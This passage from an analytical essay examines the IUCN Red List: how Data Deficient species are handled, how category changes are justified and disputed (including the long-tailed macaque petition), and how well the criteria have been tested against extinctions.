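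The classifier predicted that 63 of the 123 species were threatened, and 62 turned out to be. The totals were so close because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. It classified 94 individual species correctly, or 76 percent. Of the 60 species it labelled "not threatened", 14 were in fact threatened, or 23 percent, about three times the error rate in the larger test. So the claim that the classifier rarely understates the danger does not seem to hold for DD species, the ones it was built for.

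The 123 species are not a random sample either. Assessors could place them because enough information had turned up, which probably happens sooner for common species. But biologists may have looked harder at species they were worried about. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

The range maps are another weakness. A DD species often has a small mapped range because few people have looked for it, but a small range is also a usual sign of danger. A classifier that relies on range size can therefore rate a species as threatened when it has only been poorly surveyed. Borgelt and colleagues also did not distinguish between the reasons for a DD listing, so their results combine species known from fewer than five records, species with no record since 1970, newly discovered species, and species for which only the threats are unclear.

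Other predictions differ widely for some groups. Borgelt and colleagues put the threatened share of DD reptiles at 59 percent. *Automated assessment reveals that the extinction risk of reptiles is widely underestimated* puts it at 29 percent, against 21 percent for reptiles with a known category and 26 percent for those that are NE. An earlier study by Bland and Böhm put the share at only 19 percent for 292 land-dwelling DD reptiles. Borgelt and colleagues point out that they included marine and freshwater reptiles, which may be in more danger, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. For DD mammals, the estimates are much closer, at 61 and 64 percent.

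Predictions can also be too low. *Extinction risk and conservation of the world's sharks and rays* reported in 2014 that 487 of the 1,041 known sharks, rays and their relatives were DD. Assessors had listed 181 species as threatened, and a model predicted that at least 68 of the DD species were also threatened, which brought the estimate to 24 percent of the total. In the 2021 reassessment, *Overfishing drives over one-third of all sharks and rays* reported that 391 of 1,199 species were listed as threatened, or 32.6 percent. Much of the increase came from new information rather than new declines, so the 2014 model had probably missed many threatened species. Judging from the published percentages, the DD share fell from 47 percent to about 13 percent over the same period.

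Reassessment can move a DD species to a threatened category or to Least Concern. The Small Mammal Specialist Group's *The movers and shakers in the recent small mammal Red List update* (2025) reported that two burrowing Asian rats moved from DD to Least Concern because both appear to be widespread. Three of the species in the Indian Ocean study also moved from DD to Least Concern.

DD species are probably threatened more often than others, and a reasonable guess is that about half of them are threatened in the groups with range maps. The evidence is too weak to settle the status of any one species. It also cannot produce a listing, because a listing must name the criterion the species meets, and this kind of classifier does not test the criteria.

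### What happens to a species without a category

Laws and funds that cover only threatened species leave DD species out, regardless of how IUCN says the label should be read. Claerhoudt describes how this works under the Convention on Migratory Species, a treaty on animals that regularly cross national borders. A species is eligible for the treaty's stricter list, Appendix I, if the Red List classes it as Endangered, Critically Endangered or Extinct in the Wild. The parties have agreed that considering a DD species for that list "would be exceptional". They can still add one to the less strict Appendix II if the proposal for that species is good enough.

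Claerhoudt objects that this rule implies DD species are unlikely to be threatened. The parties may only have wanted positive evidence before imposing strict duties on governments, which is defensible. But whatever their reason, the rule has the same effect on a DD species that is in fact Endangered.

The Ramsar Convention, the treaty on wetlands, has a similar gap. Under one of its criteria, a wetland is internationally important if it supports Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered species, but supporting DD species does not count. The Red List Index, which governments use to track progress towards biodiversity targets, also excludes DD species because it requires a known category at several points in time.

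Funding tends to follow the same pattern. According to Fuller Lab's *A good problem to have*, many grant programmes give priority to species in the three threatened categories. Claerhoudt notes that research and conservation programmes for DD species receive substantially less funding than others, and that policymakers commonly treat DD as Least Concern.

In 2025 two birds from the eastern Congo Basin, the Itombwe owl and Prigogine's greenbul, moved from Endangered to DD, according to Search for Lost Birds' *2025 Red List Changes for Lost Birds*. Nobody has a confirmed record of the owl since 1995 or of the greenbul since 1980, so any other category would have been guesswork. The change follows the rule and reflects how little is known. But a fund that pays only for threatened species can no longer support a search for the owl, even though nobody has learned anything reassuring about it.

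Claerhoudt discusses a proposal to treat every DD species as Endangered or Critically Endangered until better data arrive. This would shift the burden of proof, giving a mining company that wanted to build in a DD species' habitat a reason to pay for a survey, whereas now it may be better off without one. It would also add 22,748 species to the roughly 48,600 listed as threatened. If half of the added species are safe, more than 11,000 of the new listings would be mistakes. Claerhoudt concedes that the proposal could further politicise the assessments.

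Other proposals leave the DD category as it is but change how its species are treated. Governments could give them some precautionary protection, or IUCN could flag the ones that are probably threatened. The 123 reassessed species give a rough idea of the trade-off. Treating all of them as threatened would have covered the 62 that were, with 61 false alarms. Flagging only those the classifier picked out would have covered 48 of the 62, with 15 false alarms.

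Flagging looks like the better starting point because it keeps the Red List category as a plain record of the evidence and leaves lawmakers to decide how to treat a species when the evidence is missing. Few have decided this explicitly. Most laws attach consequences to the threatened categories and none to DD, so in practice a DD species gets the same treatment as a safe one.

### Which species to look at again first

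Assessors have too little time and money to reassess 22,748 species, so Cazalis and colleagues ranked 6,887 of them, covering mammals, reptiles, amphibians, fishes, dragonflies and damselflies. They predicted whether an assessor who looked at a species today could give it a category, rather than whether the species was threatened.

The ranking combines three quantities:

- **The chance of getting a category now.** A statistical model compares the DD species with those that have a category, using measures of how much is known about each. These include the number of records in the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an open database of sightings and specimens, the number of scientific articles, the density of roads in the range, and how often there is armed conflict in the countries where the species lives.
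- **The rise in that chance since the last assessment.** The model runs once with the records and articles available then, and once with those available now.
- **Recent habitat loss.** Satellite maps show how much suitable habitat has disappeared over the period that criterion A uses.

A species that has lost at least 20 percent of its habitat gets the top score of 1, because it may qualify as Near Threatened or worse. For every other species, the score depends equally on the first two quantities.

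Without the habitat rule, the ranking would have steered assessors away from many of the species that most need a listing. The species that are easiest to classify tend to be fairly common and have large ranges. Most of them will turn out to be Least Concern, so classifying them improves the statistics but protects very little.

The damselfly *Elattoneura campioni* has become easier to assess. When it was last assessed, in 2010, the database held no records of it, and the model estimates that it had a 6 percent chance of getting a category. Since then 29 records and two articles have appeared, and the estimated chance has risen to 54 percent. The records suggest that the species is more widespread than previously thought. The bat *Hypsugo vordermanni* also ranks high, but because it may be threatened. Its 2015 assessment lacked information on population trends, but the forest in its range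 has shrunk by 31 percent, which could be enough to list it as Vulnerable.

Across the whole set, 1,907 species had a better than even chance of getting a category, and for 624 the chance had risen by more than 25 percentage points. The number of GBIF records was among the three most important predictors in every group. The chance rises steeply with the first few records and levels off after a few tens, so for many species a modest amount of fieldwork, or digitising a drawer of museum specimens, could be enough to allow a category. The records need checking, though, because several for one high-ranking snake lay well outside its known range.

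Cazalis and colleagues checked the ranking against 180 DD species that assessors had since reassessed. The 107 species that received a category had an average score of 0.39, compared with 0.24 for the 73 that stayed DD. The gap was widest for amphibians, narrower for reptiles and too small to be meaningful for fishes. The assessors had not seen the ranking, so the comparison shows that it can predict which species they will manage to classify, but not yet that it helps them classify more.

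## Changing a category and acting on it

IUCN (2016) asks the specialists responsible for each group to reassess every species at least every ten years, and preferably every five, if they have the money. When new figures point to a different category, the rules for moving the species depend on whether the new category is for higher or lower risk.

A species moves to a higher-risk category without delay. The Montserrat oriole, for example, went from Near Threatened in 1994 to Critically Endangered in 2000, after volcanic eruptions destroyed two-thirds of its remaining forest. A move to a lower-risk category has to wait until the species has met none of the criteria for its current category for at least five years.

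### Five years on the way down

The five years begin when the data first show that the species no longer meets the criteria, whatever the date of the last assessment. Suppose a parrot is Endangered under criterion D, and its population rises above 250 mature individuals in 2018. An assessor in 2021 has to keep it as Endangered. An assessor in 2025 can move it to Vulnerable immediately, even if nobody had assessed it since 2010. If the assessor can't tell in which year the parrot passed 250, the five years begin in the year of the current assessment, and the parrot stays Endangered until they end.

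The assessor also has to test the parrot against all five criteria before moving it to a lower category, because even if its numbers have recovered, it may still qualify for the higher one because of its small range. For a species reintroduced after being Extinct in the Wild, the wait is five years or until the released animals produce viable offspring, whichever is longer.

The delay stops a species near a threshold from switching category with every good or bad year. It also makes the list lag behind real recoveries, which places some burden on people who live with the restrictions. The length of the wait seems to be a convention. Unlike the period for criterion A, it does not depend on generation length, so it covers five generations of a mayfly but only an eighth of a generation for a whale that breeds at an average age of 40.

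The one exception is that a species whose original listing was a mistake moves to the correct category at once, again after a check against all the criteria. This exception makes the list much more credible, but it also gives anyone who wants a species moved quickly a reason to argue that the original listing was wrong.

### Recovery or better counting

Assessors must therefore record why a category changed. A *genuine* change is one in the species itself. A *non-genuine* change comes from something else, such as new information, a decision to split one species into two, a misreading of the criteria, or a different attitude to risk on the assessor's part. In IUCN's worked cases, two species go from Endangered to Vulnerable, and both have 400 mature individuals at the second assessment:

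| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Known population at the first assessment | 150 | 150 |
| The same population now | 350 | 200 |
| Stable subpopulation found since | 50 | 200 |
| Total now | 400 | 400 |
| Reason recorded | Genuine | New information |

Species A grew past the limit of 250 even without counting the newly found animals. Species B passed it only because 200 more animals were found. Those animals had been there all along, so Species B should have been listed as Vulnerable the first time.

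The assessor may not record both kinds of reason for one change. The change counts as genuine only if the real growth or decline was enough by itself to cross the threshold. This rule can be awkward to apply near the threshold. Suppose a known population grew from 150 to 245 and biologists also found a stable group of ten. The known population would still be just short of 250, which points to new information as the reason for the change. Yet the true total rose from 160 to 255, so the species did cross the threshold through real growth.

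IUCN uses only genuine changes to calculate the Red List Index, which tracks the state of whole groups of species over time. Otherwise, better surveys could be mistaken for recovery. AI developers have a similar problem when a model's score rises because testers have improved their method.

Sometimes a real change is discovered years after it happened. The Ethiopian bush-crow moved from Vulnerable to Endangered in 2005, after biologists found that they encountered it 80 percent less often in 2003 than in 1989. At a constant rate, that decline would have passed the 50 percent threshold for Endangered after about six years. IUCN therefore assigned the change to the period from 1994 to 2000, when the bird had crossed the threshold.

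### Why Extinct needs stronger proof

When assessors are unsure how threatened a species is, IUCN wants them to lean towards the more severe category, unless that category is Extinct. It wants them to lean away from Extinct because wrongly listing a surviving species as extinct can contribute to its extinction. Biologists call this mistake the *Romeo error*, after Romeo, who kills himself because he wrongly believes Juliet is dead.

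The term first referred to the Cebu flowerpecker, a small bird from one island in the Philippines. Ornithologists considered it extinct because they presumed none of its forest remained. Others found it alive in 1992, at least 40 years later and 86 years after the last record.

The old rule allowed a species to be counted as extinct after 50 years without a sighting, according to Discover's *How Do We Know When a Species Is Extinct?*. The current standard requires "no reasonable doubt" that the last individual has died, and surveyors must have searched all known or likely habitat over a period suited to the species' life cycle.

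If assessors always wait for this near-certainty before declaring a species extinct, the list will show too few extinctions. IUCN therefore tags Critically Endangered species as *Possibly Extinct* when they have probably died out but might survive. The tag is not a separate category, so these species still count as threatened and can attract money for a search.

IUCN recommends estimating the probability of extinction in two ways to choose between the tag and the Extinct category. In the first, the assessor estimates the probability that threats were severe enough, for long enough, to wipe out the species wherever they occurred, and the probability that they covered its whole range. If these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.8, and the two conditions are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.76.

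The other way uses past records and failed searches. For each search, the assessor estimates how much of the habitat it covered, how likely the searchers were to come across the species if it was there, and how likely they were to recognise it. If these figures are 60, 70 and 90 percent, one search has a 38 percent chance of finding a surviving species, and five independent searches would all miss it about 9 percent of the time.

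IUCN recommends the tag when the probability of extinction is at least 0.5 but below 0.9, and the category Extinct when it is 0.9 or higher. If the two methods disagree and are about equally uncertain, assessors use the lower figure. IUCN treats these thresholds as guidance and based them on the costs of each kind of mistake. Even so, 0.9 seems low for "no reasonable doubt", because if ten species were listed as Extinct at exactly that probability, one of them would probably be alive.

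For extinction statistics, IUCN advises adding up the probabilities that each species is extinct instead of counting listings. If no better figures exist, each Extinct species counts as 0.95 and each Possibly Extinct one as 0.70, so ten of each would make 16.5 extinctions. This total depends much less on where the thresholds lie than a count of listings does.

IUCN can declare a species extinct long after the last sighting. The slender-billed curlew, a migratory wading bird, has been missing since 1995, according to the blog article *Slender-billed curlew*. IUCN declared it extinct in October 2025.

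### Reviews and petitions

At least one reviewer who took no part in the assessment has to agree with a new category before it appears on the list. Assessors and reviewers both sign declarations about conflicts of interest. IUCN's central Red List Unit then checks a sample of assessments for correct use of the criteria.

Anyone can challenge a current listing, but only on the basis of the criteria and supporting evidence, not on political, emotional or economic grounds. Under the 2016 procedure, which IUCN has since updated, the challenger and the responsible specialists first have four months to reach agreement. If they fail, each side has another four months to submit a justification of no more than eight pages. The Standards and Petitions Committee, which had seven members in 2023, then consults confidential reviewers and makes a ruling. The process takes about 14 months if everyone uses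 the time allowed. Rulings are rare. The committee made one in 2023, according to IUCN's report for that year.

#### The long-tailed macaque

The long-tailed macaque is a monkey from Southeast Asia that laboratories use in medical research. In 2022 IUCN moved it from Vulnerable to Endangered, because assessors expected its population to fall by at least half over three generations. The National Association for Biomedical Research (NABR), an American group that represents users of research animals, petitioned against the listing in September 2023. NABR called the scientific case for the listing "biased", according to the Foundation for Biomedical Research's *IUCN Standards and Petitions Committee Accepts NABR's Petition*.

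The committee's ruling, published as IUCN (2024), upheld some of the complaints. The assessors had used a generation length of about 14 years, based partly on the lifespans of captive animals. NABR proposed nine years, and the committee settled on ten. The assessors had also calculated a 50 percent decline over ten years in a protected area in Cambodia, apparently by comparing the first and last counts in a series that varied widely. A curve fitted to all the counts gave a decline of just under 30 percent.

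Neither correction changes the category that the Cambodian data suggest. If the population loses 30 percent every ten years, generation lengths of 9, 10 and 14 years give reductions of about 62, 66 and 78 percent over three generations. All three fall between the thresholds for Endangered and Critically Endangered.

It was less clear whether the population was declining at all. The researchers who collected the data had called it stable, because only 71 percent of their repeated analyses showed a decline and they required 95 percent. The committee replied that a 95 percent standard makes false alarms less likely but missed declines more likely, and that Red List decisions have to balance the two risks. It considered 71 percent enough to suspect a reduction of more than 60 percent.

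The committee was right about the standard, but its figure of 71 percent was too high because it is the share of analyses that showed *any* decline. If the uncertainty in the yearly rate follows a bell curve, the chance that the reduction exceeds 50 percent is a little under 60 percent. That still favours Endangered, though only for one site. The committee added that this site had unusually good protection, so losses elsewhere could well be as large.

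The committee found the evidence for Endangered adequate but the assessment badly organised and full of emotive words such as "insidious". It asked for a new assessment within eight months, with a table of the evidence for each region, an account of how the assessors had gathered expert opinion, and the range of plausible categories. Without an acceptable reassessment, the macaque would return to its previous category, or to Data Deficient if the database could not handle that. This condition was harsh because the species could have lost a listing that the committee thought justified, but it gave the assessors a strong reason to document their case properly.

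The macaque stayed Endangered in the meantime, and the new assessment, which IUCN published in October 2025, kept it in that category. The assessment reports an inferred decline of 50 to 70 percent over the past 30 years, according to Aarhus University, where the lead assessor, Malene Friis Hansen, is a fellow. The committee approved the assessment 25 months after the first petition. NABR (2025) still maintains that the assessments misrepresent the data.

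### What a listing sets off

An IUCN category has no legal force of its own. IUCN estimates extinction risk and leaves others to decide how to respond. Its paper for CITES calls an assessment of threat necessary but not sufficient for setting priorities. A government also has to consider the cost of helping a species, the chance of success, the benefit to other species in the same habitat, and whether the species has any close relatives. For example, it may reasonably spend its money on a Vulnerable plant that it can save rather than a Critically Endangered one that it probably can't.

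Governments, parties to treaties such as CITES, companies and funders decide the consequences of a species' category, each under their own rules. Akçakaya and colleagues name the Global Environment Facility, a large international fund, among the donors that rely on Red List data. The Red List therefore supplies only the first half of a trigger rule, from evidence to category. Those who use the list decide whether to write the second half, from category to action.

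The macaque shows how wide that gap can be. *Removal from the wild endangers the once widespread long-tailed macaque*, which Hansen co-wrote, describes how campaigners for the species' protection petitioned the US Fish and Wildlife Service in 2023 to list it under the Endangered Species Act. By July 2026, four years after the macaque became Endangered on the Red List, the agency had twice declined to consider protecting it, according to Mongabay's *US declines to protect endangered monkeys used in medical research* (2026). Akçakaya and colleagues class the American law among systems that focus mainly on threats, whereas the Red List combines threats with population trends and the species' biology.

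Indonesia, where the macaque lives in the wild, is moving towards more trade. CNA's *Indonesia's renewed macaque export push pits research demand against conservation concerns* (2026) reports that officials expect exports to benefit local communities and reduce conflicts between people and monkeys. Animal welfare groups say exports could undermine the species' protection.

Keeping assessment separate from action clearly helps. IUCN does not accept economic grounds, so NABR could not argue that an Endangered listing would hurt medical research. It had to argue about generation lengths and population counts, which improved the assessment. But the separation restricts arguments more than it affects people's motives. Assessors often care what happens to the species they study, and NABR had an obvious interest too. Published evidence and an outside committee are therefore more useful safeguards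 than expecting everyone involved to be neutral.

#### When good news is unwelcome

The separation is also harder to maintain when a species recovers. Akçakaya and colleagues report disputes in which people saw a move to a lower-risk category as a danger to the conservation work that had made the recovery possible. They answer that IUCN never meant the list to be the sole basis for funding decisions. That describes the list's purpose fairly, but it doesn't help a project whose donor pays only for threatened species. If the money stops and the species declines again, it will return to its old category, probably with fewer staff to look after it.

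Until 2022, assessors could list a species as Near Threatened if it would probably become threatened within five years of its conservation programme ending. IUCN dropped this rule because a species in any category may depend on conservation, and the category is meant to show present risk. One sentence in the 2024 guidelines still describes the old rule.

A separate measure, the Green Status of Species, now estimates how far a species is from full recovery and how much it depends on conservation. The Iberian lynx, for example, is Vulnerable on the Red List, but its Green Status is "Largely Depleted", according to IUCN's *What's New*. A donor who looks at both measures can see that a species may still need conservation work after its extinction risk falls.

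### Changing the rules themselves

The criteria have not changed since 2001, but IUCN has updated the guidelines 16 times. The updates cover new methods, such as using climate models to project declines, and clear up ambiguities, such as how to measure a range.

Criteria and guidelines are less distinct than this suggests. The guidelines introduced probability thresholds for Extinct in 2019 and changed Near Threatened in 2022, and both changes can move a species into a different category. Assessors record category changes caused by new guidelines as non-genuine, which keeps them from being mistaken for real recoveries or declines.

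Changes to the criteria themselves face a much higher bar. Akçakaya and colleagues set six conditions for a major change, such as a new criterion or a different threshold:

1. There must be a causal reason to expect a link with extinction over the next 10 to 100 years, and data that confirm it.
2. Researchers must test that link without using the species' existing Red List categories.
3. They must consider both false alarms and missed species.
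4. A new measure must reduce uncertainty or move some species to a higher-risk category.
5. It must apply to most kinds of organism and be practical for several groups.
6. The overall level of risk in each category must stay about the same.

The second condition prevents a circular test. A measure that closely matched the current categories would mostly repeat what the criteria already cover, and a poor match would not show whether the measure or the categories were wrong. The fourth follows from the rule that the most severe result counts, because an extra criterion under which a species looked safe would not change its category. The fourth is also in tension with the sixth, because a new criterion has to move some species into more severe categories, but if it moves too many, the categories no longer mean what they did.

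Proposals to add a criterion for genetic diversity show how hard the conditions are to meet. The causal argument for such a criterion is good, since inbred populations are more fragile. But Akçakaya and colleagues say the usual measures of genetic diversity are linked to extinction risk mainly in very small populations, about the size criterion D already covers. They also argue that genetic damage mostly shows up as falling numbers and shrinking ranges, which assessors already measure. They know of no published proposal for a major change that meets all six conditions.

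IUCN is working on a faster route for smaller corrections. One candidate would count species that are Extinct in the Wild as threatened.

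## Do the criteria pick out the species that go extinct?

A Critically Endangered listing under criterion E is a forecast that the species has at least a 50 percent chance of going extinct within ten years or three generations. A listing can prompt a hunting ban or a breeding programme, and if the species then survives, the forecast may have been wrong or the rescue may have worked. Akçakaya and colleagues conclude that nobody can test the Red List simply by following species after their assessment. AI developers who add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold will have the same difficulty, because the absence of a disaster will not show whether the model was dangerous.

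*Analysing biodiversity and conservation knowledge products to support regional environmental assessments* reports that ornithologists have tried a version of this check anyway. They compared the rates at which birds moved between categories with the rates implied by criterion E's thresholds, using data on all the world's birds from 1988 to 2004 and Australia's birds from 1750 to 2000. The rates broadly matched, except that far fewer Critically Endangered birds went extinct than predicted.

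The researchers suggested that conservationists had saved many of these birds, since they concentrate on the most threatened species. Discover Wildlife's *Measuring avian extinction rates around the world* reports that Critically Endangered birds are now at least twice as likely to move to a safer category as to go extinct. But the shortfall would also appear if many of the birds had never been in as much danger as their category implied. Part of it may arise because IUCN intends criteria A to D to be more precautionary than E.

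For better evidence, researchers have turned to species that are already extinct, to simulated species, and to comparisons with other ways of estimating risk.

### Assessing species that are already extinct

In *Protocol for listing threatened species can forecast extinction*, Keith, McCarthy and colleagues (2004) gave eight assessors 18 pairs of related bird or mammal species, with one extinct and one living species in each pair. The assessors applied several systems for ranking risk, including IUCN's, to data that predated both the extinction and the Red List.

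Individual assessors varied substantially. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the data and used the assessors' consensus, the rankings agreed with the outcome in 70 to 80 percent of pairs and contradicted it in 10 to 20 percent. That is about 13 or 14 pairs right and two or three wrong, with the rest presumably tied. If 13 were right and three wrong, tossing a coin would do as well only about one time in a hundred, so the systems do contain information about risk. But with so few pairs, the true success rate could be from a little over 50 to about 96 percent.

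The systems also did about as well as the assessors' own subjective judgement. The test therefore gives no reason to think numerical rules predict extinction better than well-informed experts do. The advantage of the rules is that others can check how the assessors reached the result.

A paired test shows whether the extinct species in each pair ranked above the surviving one, but not whether the thresholds are in the right place. It also can't show what share of today's threatened species will go extinct, because half of the species in the test were extinct by design.

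#### The passenger pigeon

The passenger pigeon was once the most abundant bird in North America. Commercial hunters killed it in huge numbers from the mid-19th century, and the last known individual died in the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914. *Present-day risk assessment would have predicted the extinction of the passenger pigeon* (Stanton, 2014) examines when the bird would have qualified as threatened if the Red List had existed.

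Nobody knows exactly how fast the pigeons bred or how many the hunters took, so Stanton built 6,000 versions of a population model with different plausible values. She ran each version 1,000 times, from 1800 to 1900. Commercial hunting began in 1845 in the versions that included it. She applied criteria A2, C and D to every year of every run of the 467 versions in which the population fell to 1,000 females in at least one run. She left out the criteria that depend on forecasts, because she would have been using the model to predict its own results.

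The pigeon went extinct in 21,297 of these 467,000 runs, on average in 1892. In more than 90 percent of those runs, it qualified for a threatened category by 1855, ten years after commercial hunting began. On average, it was continuously in a threatened category for 43 years before it died out, including 23 years as Critically Endangered.

Almost all of this warning came from the rate of decline under A2. The bird's range was too large for B or D2 throughout, and it met criterion C in only 50 runs, shortly before extinction. This strongly supports the drafters' decision not to cap population size in criterion A.

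Stanton assumed that someone had counted the pigeons accurately every year, but nobody had. In the 1870s and 1880s, several states passed laws to control the hunting, but hunters largely ignored them, and people still thought the bird was plentiful. The criteria could have given decades of warning, but only if someone had kept a reliable series of counts.

### How many years of warning

In a simulation, researchers know when a species goes extinct and can calculate how long before then it first met the criteria. *Warning times for species extinctions due to climate change* (Stanton, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2015) simulates reptiles and amphibians with small ranges in the United States, assuming greenhouse gas emissions continue unchecked. It defines warning time as the number of years a species was continuously in a threatened category before extinction.

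With all the criteria available, the median warning time was 62 years, and 99 percent of the runs that ended in extinction had more than 20 years of warning. Warning times were substantially shorter when the researchers used only one criterion at a time, as an assessor with little data might have to. In that case, more frequent assessments added about a decade.

Half of the species that died out did so within 20 years of becoming Critically Endangered. The researchers therefore recommend starting conservation work as soon as a species becomes Vulnerable. Laws that protect only Endangered or Critically Endangered species, as the stricter list of the Convention on Migratory Species does, lose much of the warning the criteria provide.

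In *Detecting extinction risk from climate change by IUCN red list criteria*, Keith, Mahony and colleagues chose the hip-pocket frog, which they expected to be a difficult case. The frog lives in cool mountain forests in eastern Australia. Its generations are short, so criterion A covers only a short period, while the climate changes over many decades. The researchers combined maps of the frog's future habitat with a population model and ran 1,000 simulations for each of eight climate projections.

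In the worst projection, the frog went extinct in 2095. It qualified as Vulnerable under criterion E in 2010, 85 years before it went extinct, but did not qualify under criterion A until 2050. In a ninth scenario with a stable climate, it correctly remained Least Concern throughout.

| Simulated species | Starting point | Warning before extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger pigeon | Any threatened category | 43 years (mean) |
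| Passenger pigeon | Critically Endangered | 23 years (mean) |
| US reptiles and amphibians | Any threatened category | 62 years (median) |
| US reptiles and amphibians | Critically Endangered | Under 20 years in half of extinctions |
| Hip-pocket frog, worst projection | Vulnerable under E | 85 years |
| Hip-pocket frog, worst projection | Vulnerable under A | 45 years |

The 85 years are probably too optimistic, because the same model determined when the frog died out and supplied the extinction probability for criterion E. Stanton avoided this circularity with the pigeon. A real assessor would have a less accurate model, or none. In several of the frog simulations without E, the species stayed at Least Concern for decades although its risk of extinction within a century exceeded 10 percent, the threshold for Vulnerable. Nobody had applied E to this frog, even though the data were good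 enough.

#### A less favourable test

In *Models used for Red List assessments underestimate climate-related extinction risk*, Keuth, Fritz and Zurell (2026) tested the methods that IUCN recommends for species threatened by climate change. They created 16 virtual species and warmed the climate until all of them died out. The ranges of half the species shrank towards the cold edge of the map. The other half had to move to new areas as the old ones became too warm.

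Under IUCN's guidelines, assessors can use a *species distribution model* to predict a population decline for criterion A3. This statistical model relates a species' known locations to the climate there and maps where that climate will occur in the future. IUCN assumes that a 30 percent loss of suitable habitat means a 30 percent loss of population, but acknowledges that this is uncertain.

For the species whose ranges only shrank, the method worked well enough. Their numbers fell more slowly than their habitat at first and then collapsed after about half of it had gone, but the habitat maps still put them in each category at almost the same time as their true numbers did. For the species that had to move, the warnings came late. The maps included newly suitable land that most of these species could not reach in time, so their numbers fell much faster than their mapped habitat. The table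 shows how many years after the warming began these species first qualified for each category under A3:

| Category | Using true population | Using habitat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 1.9 | 10.7 |
| Endangered | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| Critically Endangered | 14.2 | 25.1 |

Criterion E gave even less warning for Endangered and Critically Endangered, up to 20 years less than A3. The probability of extinction stayed low for a long time and then rose steeply, so it reached the thresholds only when the species was nearly gone.

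This seems to contradict the frog study, in which E gave the earliest warning. Keuth and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how well the modellers knew their species, because the estimated probability of extinction rises more gradually when the values in the model are less certain. The two results also concern different categories. The frog first qualified as Vulnerable, for which E covers the next 100 years, while the late warnings were for categories in which E covers only 10 or 20 years for short-lived species.

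Keuth and colleagues recommend that assessors first check whether a species' range is likely to move. If it is, they should simulate the population itself and apply A3 to the predicted numbers. That is sensible, but few species have the breeding and dispersal data this requires.

### Agreement with other systems

*Correlations among Extinction Risks Assessed by Different Systems of Threatened Species Categorization* (O'Grady, Burgman and colleagues, 2004) applied three systems to the same 55 species and populations, nearly all birds and mammals. The systems were IUCN's criteria, a points system from Florida's wildlife agency, and a system from NatureServe, an American conservation organisation, in which experts weigh 12 factors. One researcher collected the data for all three, so differences between assessors' data could not affect the results.

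The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two systems put the species in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlations between the three systems ranged from 0.58 to 0.69. The systems agreed more closely on which cases were at the highest risk. Of the 34 cases that were Critically Endangered under IUCN's criteria, 32 were also in NatureServe's highest risk class.

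The researchers also compared each system with the probability of extinction within 100 years estimated by population models. The correlations were only 0.28 to 0.37, partly because such models are inaccurate for any one species, and partly because 34 of the 55 cases were in the same Red List category, which left few differences in rank to compare. Still, the systems agreed with one another much better than with the extinction risk they are supposed to predict. They all use population size, range and trends, so they can share the same mistakes.

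In a related study of 45 species and populations, the same team found that current population size and its rate of change best predicted the modelled risk. This supports criteria A, C and D more than B, the criterion assessors use most. The support is modest because population models are built largely from population sizes and trends.

#### Commercial fish

The systems disagreed most about the southern bluefin tuna, the species at the centre of the 1990s dispute about exploited fish. IUCN's criteria rated it Critically Endangered because of its rapid decline, but NatureServe's system rated it only Vulnerable, and Florida's ranked it the least threatened of all 55 species. This does not show which system was right. The systems would have disagreed in a similar way about the passenger pigeon in 1860, when it was still very abundant but declining fast.

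Fisheries scientists use *stock assessments* to estimate the size of a fish population and whether fishing is sustainable. Akçakaya and colleagues report relatively high agreement between Red List categories and stock assessments, citing comparisons that cover the north-east Atlantic, Europe's marine fishes, and tunas, billfishes and sharks. They say this is not conclusive. A population classed as overfished in a stock assessment is not necessarily close to extinction. The agreement makes it less likely that criterion A routinely flags well-managed fish, which was the main complaint, but it provides little evidence of how many flagged species would die out.

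### When assessors disagree

The eight assessors in the test with pairs had the same evidence but produced very different results. Akçakaya and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the assessors interpreted the evidence when estimating the numbers that go into the criteria. The thresholds are fixed, but assessors have to decide what a few old records imply about population size. In the dispute over the long-tailed macaque, for example, the two sides and the committee arrived at three different generation lengths.

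Collen and colleagues think differences in risk tolerance are probably the largest source of variation in Red List assessments. They see these differences most clearly in assessments of valuable exploited species, where listing a species wrongly is expensive and failing to list a threatened one may cause irreversible harm.

Combining several assessors' judgements helps because some of their errors cancel out. Suppose seven assessors each rank a pair of species correctly 65 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right 80 percent of the time. In practice, the gain is probably smaller, because assessors often work in workshops, where one confident specialist can influence everyone else's estimate.

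IUCN tries to reduce the variation with online training, a recommended risk tolerance, review by someone outside the assessment, and guidelines with worked examples. Akçakaya and colleagues cite the differences between the eight assessors as a reason for such measures, but they cite no study of how well the measures work. IUCN has updated the guidelines many times since 2004, so assessors may now agree more closely. Repeating the experiment with trained and untrained assessors would show whether they do, and would be fairly cheap.

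### Recent criticisms and IUCN's reply

Akçakaya and colleagues wrote their review partly in response to a new series of critical papers. The title of one, Edgar (2025), claims that the criteria "fail to recognise most threatened and extinct species". Edgar and other critics doubt that the criteria work for fishes, insects and plants, because their population sizes and trends are often unknown.

The review replies that assessors can apply criteria A, B and D2 without population data. This answers the claim that nobody can apply the criteria to species that lack such data, but not the claim that the criteria miss many species in danger. The simulations of reptiles and amphibians showed that a warning may come much later if assessors can test a species under only one criterion.

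Other critics object that a species can be listed as Least Concern even after losing most of its population. If hunters reduced a whale population by 90 percent more than three generations ago and it has been stable since, the loss does not count under criterion A. IUCN replies that the Red List measures current extinction risk and that the Green Status covers past losses. That is a fair answer, because a large, stable population is in little danger of extinction, even if it was once much larger.

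The review concludes that most of the recent concerns are misconceptions or relate to individual assessments. The study by Keuth and colleagues, which appeared about a month later, raises a different kind of concern. It identifies a fault in a method the guidelines recommend and shows that the fault delays warnings even with perfect data.

Many of the people who defend the system also helped to build or test it. Akçakaya and Keith co-wrote the method for uncertain data that IUCN adopted. Keith led both the test with pairs and the frog study, Akçakaya worked on the frog study and the simulations of reptiles and amphibians, and both co-wrote the review that cites this work as evidence. Their expertise is a good reason for them to do the tests, and they published their methods. But they also chose which questions to test, and researchers outside this group were the ones who showed that IUCN's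 recommended habitat models can give late warnings. More tests by outsiders would make the evidence considerably stronger.

### False alarms and misses

Most of the tests check whether the criteria miss species that die out, and few measure how often they flag species that survive. All of Keuth and colleagues' virtual species died out by design, so none could produce a false alarm. Stanton, Shoemaker and colleagues calculated warning times only for runs that ended in extinction. A rule that classed every species as threatened from the start would get excellent results on both measures.

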